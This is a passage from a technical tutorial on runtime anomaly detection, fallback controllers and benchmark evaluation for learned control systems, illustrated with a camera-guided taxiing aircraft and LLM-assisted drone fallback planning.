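Slowing down early can give a slower detector time to work. If a first alarm comes after 0.3 seconds and the aircraft brakes to 5 m/s, it has about 4.6 seconds from that alarm before it must start braking to a standstill. That is long enough for the 2-second camera window, and if the images turn out to be normal, the aircraft has lost only a little time.

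### Returning control

A switch with a single threshold can flip back and forth. Suppose drizzle keeps the detector's score around the threshold, with independent noise in each sample. At 20 samples a second, control would switch about ten times a second. Hysteresis prevents this by using a high threshold for the handover and a lower one for the return. With the thresholds two standard deviations above and below the average score, control would switch about once every 2.2 seconds. If the score also had to stay below the lower threshold for a full second, noise alone would almost never trigger a return.

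Rapid switching between two controllers can make a plant unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. Könighofer and colleagues describe an approach by Perkins and Barto that avoids this problem by letting a learner choose only among control laws that remain safe under any pattern of switching.

Returning control to the learned controller requires more than a low anomaly score. The aircraft should also be in a state where the learned controller performs well and from which the fallback could recover again. Any memory in the learned controller needs to be reset, since it may still contain data from the bad images. The score also has to be measured in conditions where the fault would show. For example, a weak actuator's score would return to normal within seconds of the aircraft stopping, even if the fault remained.

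### Keeping a fallback available

Simplex assumes that a usable fallback exists at the moment of switching. The fallback-safe controller that Sinha and colleagues tested on a simulated taxiing aircraft in 2023 makes sure of it by planning. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of commands at every step, carries out the first and then plans again. The fallback-safe version makes two plans each time:

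1. The normal plan pursues the task using the camera's position estimates.
2. The fallback plan leads to a recovery set, a group of states where the system can remain safe without the camera. For the aircraft, this means standing still.
3. Both plans must start with the same command, so the rest of the fallback plan is still available after the aircraft carries it out.
4. The fallback plan must work for every disturbance within its limits and every position error within the chosen bound.

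After an alarm, the controller follows the fallback plan from the previous step, which it based on the last estimate it treated as reliable. If the alarm comes late, the plan is less dependable because that estimate may already have been bad.

A simulated drone that had to cross a busy road shows how the second plan changes normal behaviour. Without vision, the drone could land safely on either side of the road but not on it. The controller slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a plan for landing on the far side. With another controller, which looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, the drone came down on the road.

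For the aircraft, the bound allowed errors of 1.3 m in position and 7 degrees in heading. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the allowed probability of failure set to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of those that braked would otherwise have left the runway.

Their calibration limits missed faults, whereas most of the methods described so far limit false alarms. To keep the miss rate to 5%, engineers need at least 20 calibration runs in which the position estimate exceeds the bound. The guarantee also weakens if the weather during operation differs from the weather in those runs. The method never returns control after an alarm. Sinha and colleagues say that returning it would need a more complex statistical analysis.

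### Choosing a fallback with a language model

Some anomalies call for judgement. A delivery drone may see its landing pad clearly and still need to go elsewhere because the building is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which divides this decision into a fast stage and a slow one.

The fast stage uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into a feature vector, then compares that vector with those from normal operation. If none are similar, a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous. It either lets the drone continue or picks one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

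Meanwhile, the controller keeps all the available fallbacks open. Its plans for reaching them must use the same commands until the answer is due. The drone usually slows down while it waits. If the anomaly is harmless, the drone resumes its task, so a false alarm from the fast stage causes a short delay instead of an aborted delivery.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always got the drone to the fallback region that the language model chose. The earlier fallback-safe controller, which doesn't allow for the language model's delay, did so in 23% of them, and a planner that started looking for a path only after detecting danger did so in 15%. These figures measure only whether the drone could carry out the decision, so a wrong decision would count as a success if the drone carried it out.

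The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds and planned 4 seconds ahead. But on the drone's hardware, GPT-3.5 Turbo took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason through a scene, and GPT-4 took 18.9. The safety guarantee fails if an answer comes later than the assumed limit, and Sinha and colleagues leave open what to do then. A default fallback would be an obvious choice.

A separate test of the models' judgement used written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used on the real drone, did so in 82% and 28%. The taxiing aircraft can't wait 3 seconds for an answer, so it should brake before querying the model.

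Another way to deal with the delay is to do the slow reasoning before any alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that does this. During normal operation, models that handle both images and text occasionally identify safe places to go and anticipate possible failures. When a monitor triggers, a fast planner generates a path to one of those places, avoiding regions that look unsafe. FORTRESS creates its own list of fallbacks, whereas AESOP needs one from its designers.

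FORTRESS judged safety more accurately than slow reasoning models queried only after the alarm, both on synthetic tests and on data from a four-legged robot. It also improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a real drone. One risk of preparing early is that people may have moved onto a landing site that was empty ten seconds ago.

### Two learned controllers with conventional fallbacks

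A fallback can itself be an adaptive controller. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) pairs a learned controller for a particle accelerator with extremum seeking, which keeps making small changes to the settings and follows those that improve a measured score. The learned controller sets 22 magnets quickly but is unreliable outside its training conditions. Extremum seeking needs no model of the accelerator and can adapt as the machine changes, but with 22 settings it may be slow or get stuck at a mediocre solution, so it starts from the learned controller's latest recommendation.

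The switch compresses each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to three and computes their Mahalanobis distance from normal profiles. Extremum seeking takes over when the distance exceeds a threshold. In the test, as one simulated magnet gradually moved by a metre, the distance rose from roughly 2–4 for normal profiles to 5–6 at the largest displacements. These ranges are so close that a low threshold would trigger the switch early, while a high one might trigger it too late. Saxena and Scheinker show that the distance responds to the drift, but not how much beam quality the switch would preserve. The rule also has no hysteresis, so a distance near the threshold could make the system switch back and forth between controllers.

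Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, measured the effect of switching from a learned controller to a fallback in a simulated local electricity network. The learned controller ran the generators, batteries and other equipment. The fallback was an optimiser that used a model of the electricity network to find the cheapest settings within the network's limits. The detector measured disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks that predicted the long-term result of the controller's action.

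To set the threshold, Zhang collected states in which the learned controller did much worse than a reference controller, then chose a value that missed a preset share of them. The constraint-cost gap in the table is the learned controller's extra penalty over the reference in such critical states, for violations like bad voltages and overloaded equipment.

| Share of critical calibration states missed | Episodes with fallback | Constraint-cost gap removed |
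|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The detector helps more than switching to the fallback at random. If the fallback removed the whole gap whenever it ran, using it in a random 75.8% of episodes would remove only about 75.8% of the gap. The stricter setting uses the fallback in another 14.3% of episodes but removes only 6 more percentage points of the gap.

The fallback runs in 75.8% of episodes, which makes it the main controller. The operator pays to train and maintain a learned controller but benefits from its speed in only a quarter of episodes. The optimiser also handles one time step at a time, so it doesn't save battery charge for an expensive evening. In the invented cost example from the previous section, the robust controller cost 1.6 per hour in calm weather and the fallback cost 5, so using the fallback 75.8% of the time would raise the average to about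 4.2.

Such a high rate could still be worthwhile if violations are very expensive. The rate in a real network would depend on how often conditions are unusual, and Zhang's held-out tests deliberately included many kinds of disruption. If the rate stayed near 75%, the operator should consider retraining the learned controller on the conditions that trigger the alarms, or using the optimiser all the time.

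### When the same fault disables the fallback

When a camera's lens is smeared, a fallback that steers by the same camera is useless, and a second camera behind the same wet windscreen isn't much better. Sinha and colleagues' 2023 controller therefore limits the fallback to measurements that don't depend on the failed vision system. For their aircraft, the only such measurement was speed. They assume that these measurements are always accurate, so the method doesn't cover a failure that affects both the camera and the speed sensor, such as a loss of electrical power.

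The problem can be less obvious with an optimiser. Zhang's detector responded to falsified measurements of the kind an attacker might produce. If the fallback optimiser uses the same false voltages, it will find the best settings for the wrong network state. It would need independent measurements, or a way to identify and discard the false ones.

Actuators need the same check, since a fallback that steers more cautiously still relies on the weakened steering. Braking works for both the smeared lens and the weakened steering actuator, so it is a good default for the taxiing aircraft. For each fault on their list, designers can cross out every sensor, actuator, power supply and computer that the fault might affect, then check whether the fallback can still run.

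### Handing over to a human

Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier systems for assuming that handing control to a human is always safe. Suppose a pilot who has been looking elsewhere needs 5 seconds (an invented figure) to notice the alarm, understand the situation and brake. With the 5-degree heading error, the aircraft drifts 4.4 m in that time and leaves the runway. A 5-second handover is fast enough only at speeds below about 5.8 m/s.

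Even with extra time, the pilot may struggle to take over. Something has just failed, and the pilot may have had little recent practice because the automatic system normally steers. If the alarm reads only "anomaly", the pilot can't tell from it whether to distrust the camera picture or the steering. A weak actuator will also respond weakly to the pilot's commands. Repeated false alarms would slow the pilot's response further.

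The taxiing aircraft's automatic system should therefore brake and alert the pilot at the same time. Once the aircraft has stopped, the pilot can look out of the window, test the steering and ask for a mechanic before deciding whether to continue.

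## Measuring a detector on recorded data

The builders can test a detector on recordings of normal taxiing, faults and unfamiliar conditions before they connect it to the aircraft's brakes. The result depends heavily on which recordings they use and how they summarise its scores.

### Two detectors that swap places

Besides AUROC, researchers often report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the precision of the alarms over all detection rates. Another common measure is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies.

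Here are two hypothetical camera detectors. Detector A gives 60% of anomalous images a higher score than any normal image, but its scores for the other 40% look just like those of normal images. Detector B's scores follow a bell curve for each kind of image, with anomalous images scoring two standard deviations higher on average.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.92 |
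| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 36% |
| AUPRC, half the images anomalous | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| AUPRC, 1 image in 1,000 anomalous | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Anomalous images detected at one false alarm an hour | 60% | 1.4% |

At one false alarm an hour, or one in 72,000 images, A detects over 40 times as many anomalous images as B, although B looks better in the first three rows.

AUROC averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate, so rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range. Requiring 95% detection doesn't help, because detector B would then raise about seven false alarms a second. AUPRC depends on the share of anomalies in the test set, and changing that share reverses the ranking of the detectors.

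These measures also don't account for when the misses occur. If A's misses fall on random images, its first alarm comes within two images on average, but if A misses every image of snow, it never raises an alarm in snow. The CUSUM rule would suit B's steady shift if successive scores were close to independent.

The ranking of real detectors can also depend on the metric. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, set thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images. For one network, softmax confidence missed 61.8% of outliers and a score based on the largest logit missed 56.0%, but softmax confidence had the better AUROC, at 0.811 against 0.777. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean 3,600 false alarms an hour on the runway, so neither comparison settles which score the aircraft should use.

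### Outlier sets that contain familiar objects

Many supposed outliers in the sets commonly used with ImageNet contain objects from its 1,000 classes, so they aren't outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each set for such objects. The table leaves out images they found unclear.

| Outlier set | Images containing a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
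| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the labels overlap with ImageNet's. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other ImageNet objects appear by accident, like the zebras among the striped textures.

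A detector that correctly accepts 95% of images with familiar objects and rejects every real outlier would still appear to miss about 57% of the outliers in Places, because many images labelled as outliers there contain familiar objects. These labelling errors lower the scores of good networks most. In one picture of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

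Removing the familiar objects from Species reduced the share of missed outliers by 25.6 percentage points for softmax confidence and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The familiar objects had therefore made the gap between the two methods look smaller than it was.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of the 5,879 images in their own test set, NINCO. For one pretrained network, the best method changed from ViM on the older sets to Mahalanobis on NINCO, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. But contamination may not explain all of the change, because NINCO also contains different classes, which the team chose partly for their difficulty. The team also used a network's top five guesses to help spot familiar objects, which could slightly favour similar networks.

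The older sets remain in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls NINCO reliable but also calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark. The aircraft's builders could make the same kind of mistake by labelling a whole recording "snow" when a plough had cleared part of the runway.

Averages also hide weaknesses on particular classes. The best detector on NINCO missed 27.5% of outliers on average, but it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the familiar class of sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels, another familiar class.

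### Changed conditions that should count as normal

Many image benchmarks contain only ordinary images of familiar classes and images of new classes, so a detector that reacts to any change can score well on them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced the full-spectrum tests mentioned earlier, which correct this by including images of familiar classes in changed conditions.

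Suppose the taxiing controller handles drizzle well, but its detector gives drizzle and snow the same high scores. In a test with clear images as normal and snow as anomalous, the detector's AUROC is 1. If half of the normal images show drizzle instead, the AUROC falls to 0.75.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that all the detectors it tested reacted to changed conditions. It describes two ways to label altered images of familiar classes. New-class detection counts them all as normal, while failure detection, which is close to the out-of-model-scope target described earlier, counts them as normal only if the classifier still labels them correctly.

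Failure detection is the better test for the aircraft. In this test, a drizzly image counts as an anomaly only if the position error exceeds 0.5 m.

### Trivial and mislabelled anomalies

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular benchmarks made up of time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. The benchmarks came from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a research group whose data the paper calls OMNI. Wu and Keogh argued that most of the series had at least one of four flaws.

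The first flaw is that many anomalies are trivial to find. Single lines of code solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86.1%. For 193 of them, it was enough to flag any change between neighbouring samples larger than a constant $b$, using either the signed change or its size:

$$x_t - x_{t-1} > b \quad \text{or} \quad |x_t - x_{t-1}| > b$$

Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants separately for each series, which nobody could do in operation. The 86.1% therefore overstates how well a simple detector would perform in use, but it does show that even a simple detector can score highly on these data.

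Anomalies are also unrealistically common in some series. In a few NASA series, one continuous anomaly covers more than half of the test data. Such tests are closer to ordinary classification than to detecting rare faults.

Wrong labels are another problem. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserved the label, including Independence Day and Labor Day. If a detector flagged those events, they would count as false alarms. The anomaly attributed to the New York marathon was caused by a clock change on the same day.

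Finally, many recordings end soon after a failure, so a rule that always flags the last sample has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh built a replacement archive, which now has 250 series, each with one anomaly. They confirmed some anomalies from separate evidence, such as an electrocardiogram recorded alongside a pulse signal. They created others by editing normal data, for example by replacing one right footstep with a left one in data from a person with a limp.

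Wu and Keogh consider one anomaly per series ideal, because the detector only has to output the most likely location, which is either right or wrong. *PaAno* (2026) lists this restriction among the unrealistic assumptions of older benchmarks. Both views have merit, since a single anomaly makes scoring clear but doesn't test whether the detector can determine when to raise an alarm. Wu and Keogh accept that false alarms need a separate test, which is essential for a control loop.

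Easy anomalies are still useful as a basic check. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones like those a broken camera might produce. The Mahalanobis score accepted all the plain images with one pretrained network and rejected them all with another. The researchers recommend reporting such tests as passes or failures instead of including them in an average.

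### How point adjustment inflates scores

Many time-series papers use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as flagged if the detector flags any sample within it. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that an operator who receives one alarm can look at the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly.

Suppose a detector checks ten one-second windows of taxiing. A fault lasts from window 4 to window 8, and the detector raises alarms in windows 2 and 8:

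| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After adjustment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual summary is the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of faulty windows flagged, $FP$ the number of normal windows flagged and $FN$ the number of faulty windows missed. Adjustment raises F1 from $2/(2+1+4) = 0.29$ to $10/(10+1+0) = 0.91$, although the only correct alarm came four seconds late, after the aircraft had rolled 40 m.

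Point adjustment inflates the score of random alarms especially when anomalies are long. Suppose 10,000 samples contain ten anomalies of 100 samples each, and a detector flags 3% of all samples at random. The chance that it flags at least one sample in a given anomaly is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or 95%, and one is enough for point adjustment to count the whole anomaly as detected. The adjustment raises the detector's F1 from about 0.05 to 0.86.

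Kim and colleagues claimed in 2022 that random scores might outperform several recent detectors under point adjustment, according to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022). In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) obtained an adjusted F1 of 0.89 from random scores on synthetic data. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) notes that point-adjusted measures also ignore detection delay.

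### Replacements for point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which gives full credit for an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) calculates F1 at different values of K and uses the area under the curve, so the score doesn't depend on a single K.

*TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes two scoring rules closer to an operator's needs. One counts each anomaly as a single event, however long it lasts. The other counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within its first $k$ samples. For cases where a warning at any time during the anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* prefers a composite score that combines the share of anomalies detected with the share of flagged samples that are anomalous.

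These rules give very different results for the same ten windows:

| Rule | F1 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.29 |
| Point adjustment | 0.91 |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 0.29 |
| One event per anomaly | 0.67 |
| Composite score | 0.67 |
| Alarm required within two windows | 0 |

Only the last rule would give a different score if the correct alarm had come in window 4 instead of window 8.

Other replacements give partial credit for alarms near an anomaly. The affiliation score depends on how close the alarms and anomalies are in time. Volume under the surface (VUS) widens each anomaly by a buffer and combines results over many buffer widths. Its two versions, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR, are based on AUROC and AUPRC.

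*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider buffer can raise the VUS score by chance. It borrows a correction from the study of clustering:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{V - E[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - E[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

where $V$ is the detector's score, $E[V_{\text{rand}}]$ is the average score of a random detector and $V_{\max}$ is a perfect score. In Lyu's tests, random detectors typically had a VUS-ROC of about 0.60. A detector with 0.80 would therefore have an adjusted score of only 0.5.

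Lyu also measured how far an alarm could be from the anomaly and still earn at least 90% of the best real detector's score. The limit was four typical anomaly lengths for the affiliation score, two for the AUROC-based scores and half of one for most others. For a five-second fault, four lengths is 20 seconds, long enough for the aircraft to roll 200 m.

### Settings chosen with the answers in view

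Test scores are too optimistic if researchers use the test anomalies to choose a threshold, a network layer or a window length. Time-series papers often report F1 at the threshold that maximizes it. Nobody can choose a threshold this way in operation, because doing so requires knowing where the anomalies are.

Repeating an experiment and reporting only the best run has a similar effect. Suppose a series has 1,000 samples, one of them anomalous, and a detector scores them at random. Its AUROC is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5, but the best of ten attempts averages about 0.91. AUPRC is harder to inflate this way because the anomaly in the best of ten attempts still ranks about 91st on average, where the precision is only 0.01.

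Lyu tested this effect on Wu and Keogh's 250 series, using several kinds of scores that contained no information about the anomalies. The table shows the share of series on which such a score did at least 90% as well as the best of six real detectors.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
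| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The replacement measures mostly work when a detector gets only one attempt. Lyu recommends stating the number of attempts and using measures based on precision and recall. These measures were less reliable on the Numenta data, where the best of 41 random attempts came close to the real detectors' VUS-PR on 25% of series.

Choosing the threshold without the labels also helped, but not enough to make the affiliation score reliable. The best of 41 attempts with random scores still came close to the real detectors on 66% of series.

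The choice of measure affects real detectors too. Lyu found that on 84% of the series, replacement measures disagreed about which of the six detectors was best. That figure is rough because there were only six detectors, but with disagreement this common, researchers can often pick a favourable measure after seeing the results.

### Benchmarks for learned controllers

Testing a detector in reinforcement learning requires recordings of a controller acting and the plant responding. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes the physics of some simulated environments and corrupts the images in others. Ensembles performed best of the three uncertainty methods it compares.

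*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Each fault began a third of the way through a run, leaving 334 steps to detect it. The table shows averages over all nine faults for six of the detectors. A missed fault counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
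|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (learned dynamics) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of normal states | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest delay of the eight detectors. Its threshold was the highest score from clean validation data, and scores in faulty runs often didn't exceed it until late. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of clean scores, so the delays weren't measured at equal false-alarm rates. This matters because raising alarms at random on 1% of steps would give an average delay of about 96 steps, shorter than that of five of the six detectors in the table.

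Mittag and colleagues also checked whether scores rise during a run even without a fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, separated the later part of clean runs from the earlier part with an AUROC of 0.81. Its AUROC was 0.90 when they compared faulty steps with earlier normal ones, but fell to 0.54, close to chance, when they compared faulty and clean runs at the same time steps, as in the ACTI tests described earlier.

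The result also depends on how severe the fault is. PEDM's AUROC for amplified motion rose from 0.61 at the mildest setting tested to 0.93 at the most severe. A benchmark that uses only severe faults will therefore overestimate a detector's performance.

The published results cover one controller in one environment, with eight state readings instead of camera images. Five of the nine faults alter finished recordings, so the controller never reacts to them. Every step after the fault begins counts as anomalous, even if the controller can still handle the fault, and the benchmark includes no harmless changes that the detector should ignore. It also can't show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash, because the detectors score each run after it ends.

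### What no detector can learn from normal data

Good results on many benchmarks can't establish that a detector works on every kind of outlier. Under the definition Fang uses, detection is learnable if some method, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the best possible detector of the chosen type, for every permitted combination of normal data and outliers. But the training data contain no outliers, so a method has no evidence about which combination it will face.

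A small example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose a detector measures only brightness, normal images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the test images are outliers. There are two possible kinds of outlier:

- Snow, with brightness always between 2 and 3. The best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors.
- Stray light on the lens, with brightness spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The best detector rejects everything above 0.5. It catches every outlier but also rejects half of the normal images, so its overall error is 25%.

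The training images are the same in both cases. Suppose a detector rejects every image above 1 and a fraction $q$ of those between 0.5 and 1. Its error exceeds the best possible by $0.25q$ if the outliers are snow and by $0.25(1-q)$ if they are stray light. These two excesses add up to 0.25, so at least one is 0.125 or more, no matter how many normal images we collect.

The problem disappears if the builders can rule out stray light. Fang notes that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* uses a weaker definition of learning, which does not require one amount of training data to be enough for every problem.

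Anyone who claims that a detector finds "unknown anomalies in general" should state what they assume about those anomalies. Testing on ten sets of new object classes supports a claim about similar new classes, but gives little evidence that the detector would find stray light or a weak actuator.

### A test procedure for the taxiing aircraft

The builders can avoid most of these problems by deciding how they will run the test before they look at the results:

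1. Hold out whole families of anomaly. They could choose the detector's settings using smeared lenses and strong winds, then test it on snow and weak actuators. Testing on new images of the same smeared lens would be much easier. They can then repeat the process with different families held out.
2. Check the labels. Someone should look at a random sample of the normal and anomalous recordings, with the sensor readings plotted over time. The normal recordings should include harmless changes, such as drizzle that the controller handles.
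3. Fix the threshold using normal runs that played no part in training, and don't change it after seeing the test anomalies.
4. Count false alarms per hour on further normal runs. If false alarms are independent and none occur in 30 hours, the true rate is probably below one in ten hours (with 95% confidence).
5. Report the delay separately for each family and severity, along with the share of faults missed. Averaging only the successful detections would make a detector that misses every difficult fault look fast.
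6. Compare the detector with simple baselines at the same false-alarm rate. These should include a limit on each sensor, a limit on the change between samples, and random alarms. If the builders try ten versions of their own detector, they should allow each baseline ten attempts too.

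## Testing the whole system and arguing that it is safe

Even if a camera detector passed every step of that procedure, the aircraft could still run off the runway. The alarm might leave too little time to brake, the brakes might fail, or the detector might miss the images that mislead the controller. According to *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine learning, engineers can't assure safety by analysing a learned model alone.

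### From alarms to accidents

For one kind of dangerous condition, the rate of harm is

$$h = \lambda \times P(\text{not tolerated}) \times P(\text{not rescued} \mid \text{not tolerated})$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of times per hour that the condition occurs. A rescue requires an alarm, enough time to act on it and a fallback that works.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft meets a dangerous condition once every 100 hours, and its controller mishandles one in ten. The detector raises an alarm in 99% of the mishandled cases, 95% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then works 97% of the time. The chance of a rescue is $0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.97$, or about 91.2%. The aircraft therefore leaves the runway in about 8.8% of the mishandled cases, which is about once every 11,400 hours.

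A perfect detection rate would only reduce the 8.8% to 7.9%. Getting 99% of the alarms in on time would reduce it to 4.9%.

False alarms also cause a little harm. With the CUSUM rule at an alarm level of 7, the aircraft stops needlessly about once every 3.6 days of taxiing. If one needless stop in 10,000 led to a collision, that would add about one accident every 860,000 hours of taxiing.

### When the detector and controller fail together

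The formula uses the chance of a failed rescue in the cases that the controller mishandles, which can be much higher than the detector's overall miss rate. Suppose, for example, that a line of fresh tar looks like the centreline. The controller follows it, and the detector does not flag it.

| | Smears and patchy snow | False centrelines | All dangerous conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous conditions | 90% | 10% | 100% |
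| Controller fails | 2% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Detector misses | 2% | 80% | 9.8% |
| Both fail | 0.04% | 64% | 6.4% |

Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives 0.96%, but the true rate of joint failure is 6.4%, almost seven times as high. The failures are independent within each kind of trouble, and they are correlated overall only because false centrelines are hard for both components.

Halving the misses on smears and snow would lower the detector's overall miss rate to 8.9% but leave joint failures at 6.4%. A check against satellite position that misses 10% of both kinds would have a slightly higher overall miss rate than the camera detector, but using it instead would cut joint failures to 0.98%.

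Shared sensors, training data and features can all cause this correlation. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model, whose performance is tightly coupled to the model's, from separate detectors wrapped around it. Even a separate network isn't fully independent if it learned from the same images, because both networks may lack the features needed to detect a new object.

Dependence can also help. A detector that compares steering commands with motion gets its largest residuals when the aircraft responds worst, so it may miss fewer of the dangerous faults than of the harmless ones. Finding out requires testing the controller and detector on the same cases and counting how often both fail.

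### Replay, simulation and field trials

The easiest test is to replay recorded images and readings through the detector. Replay can measure the time to the first alarm, as long as the same controller was running during the recording. It can't show what happens after the alarm, because the recorded aircraft keeps rolling at 10 m/s even if the system commands the brakes.

Replay can also make a controller look better than it is. Suppose its estimate of the distance from the centreline is 0.3 m too low on the centreline, and the error grows by half a metre for every metre the aircraft moves toward the side the error steers it to. On recordings made along the centreline, the error is always 0.3 m, within the 0.5 m tolerance. In a closed loop, the controller steers until its estimate is zero, which happens 0.6 m from the centreline, where the error is also 0.6 m and exceeds the tolerance. Ferreira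 and colleagues report that Haq and colleagues found several safety violations in simulation that offline tests had missed.

In a simulator, engineers can run the system in closed loop and inject faults. They can imitate a weak actuator by halving each steering command before it reaches the simulated aircraft. They should vary the fault's severity, speed and timing, since an actuator that fails in a bend leaves less time to respond than one that fails on the straight. They should also inject faults into the safety system itself, for example by slowing the detector's computer or weakening the brakes.

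The simulator can run each scenario twice, with and without the monitor. Here are invented results for 1,000 scenarios:

| | Finishes normally with monitor | Stops safely with monitor | Leaves the runway with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe without monitor | 910 | 38 | 2 |
| Leaves the runway without monitor | 0 | 44 | 6 |

The monitor prevents 44 accidents, fails to prevent six, causes two and stops 38 runs unnecessarily. If the engineers had simulated only the 50 dangerous scenarios, they would have missed the two accidents the monitor caused. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures for such comparisons: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. They also cite a taxiing study by Cofer and colleagues in which a system with four monitors prevented every runway exit in the experimental dataset.

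Simulated snow may not cause the same errors in a network as real snow, so the builders also need field trials. They can begin by running the detector on the real aircraft without connecting it to the brakes, which shows how often it would have intervened. Next, they can halve the steering commands on an empty taxiway at low speed, with a pilot ready to brake. Ferreira and colleagues note that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so teams must record everything and label it later to work out which alarms were justified.

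### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A single failure raises it to about 1.6%, and returning it to 1% takes around 470 trials in total. A clean record can also be luck, since a system that fails in 0.5% of trials has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

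The trials have to be a random sample of the conditions that the bound is meant to cover. A hand-picked grid of 300 speeds and faults is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't give this bound. If 300 runs are spread over only ten snowy mornings, and the outcome depends mostly on the morning, they are closer to ten trials, for which the bound is 26%.

Ordinary operation is a very slow way to prove that accidents are rare. According to Valentin and colleagues, aviation aims for at most $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour in transport aircraft. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so if each lasted two hours, the world's airlines would need about 37 years to accumulate those hours. For automated cars, *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites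 an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving may take more than 6.62 billion kilometres, which one car driving nonstop at 100 km/h would need about 7,500 years to cover.

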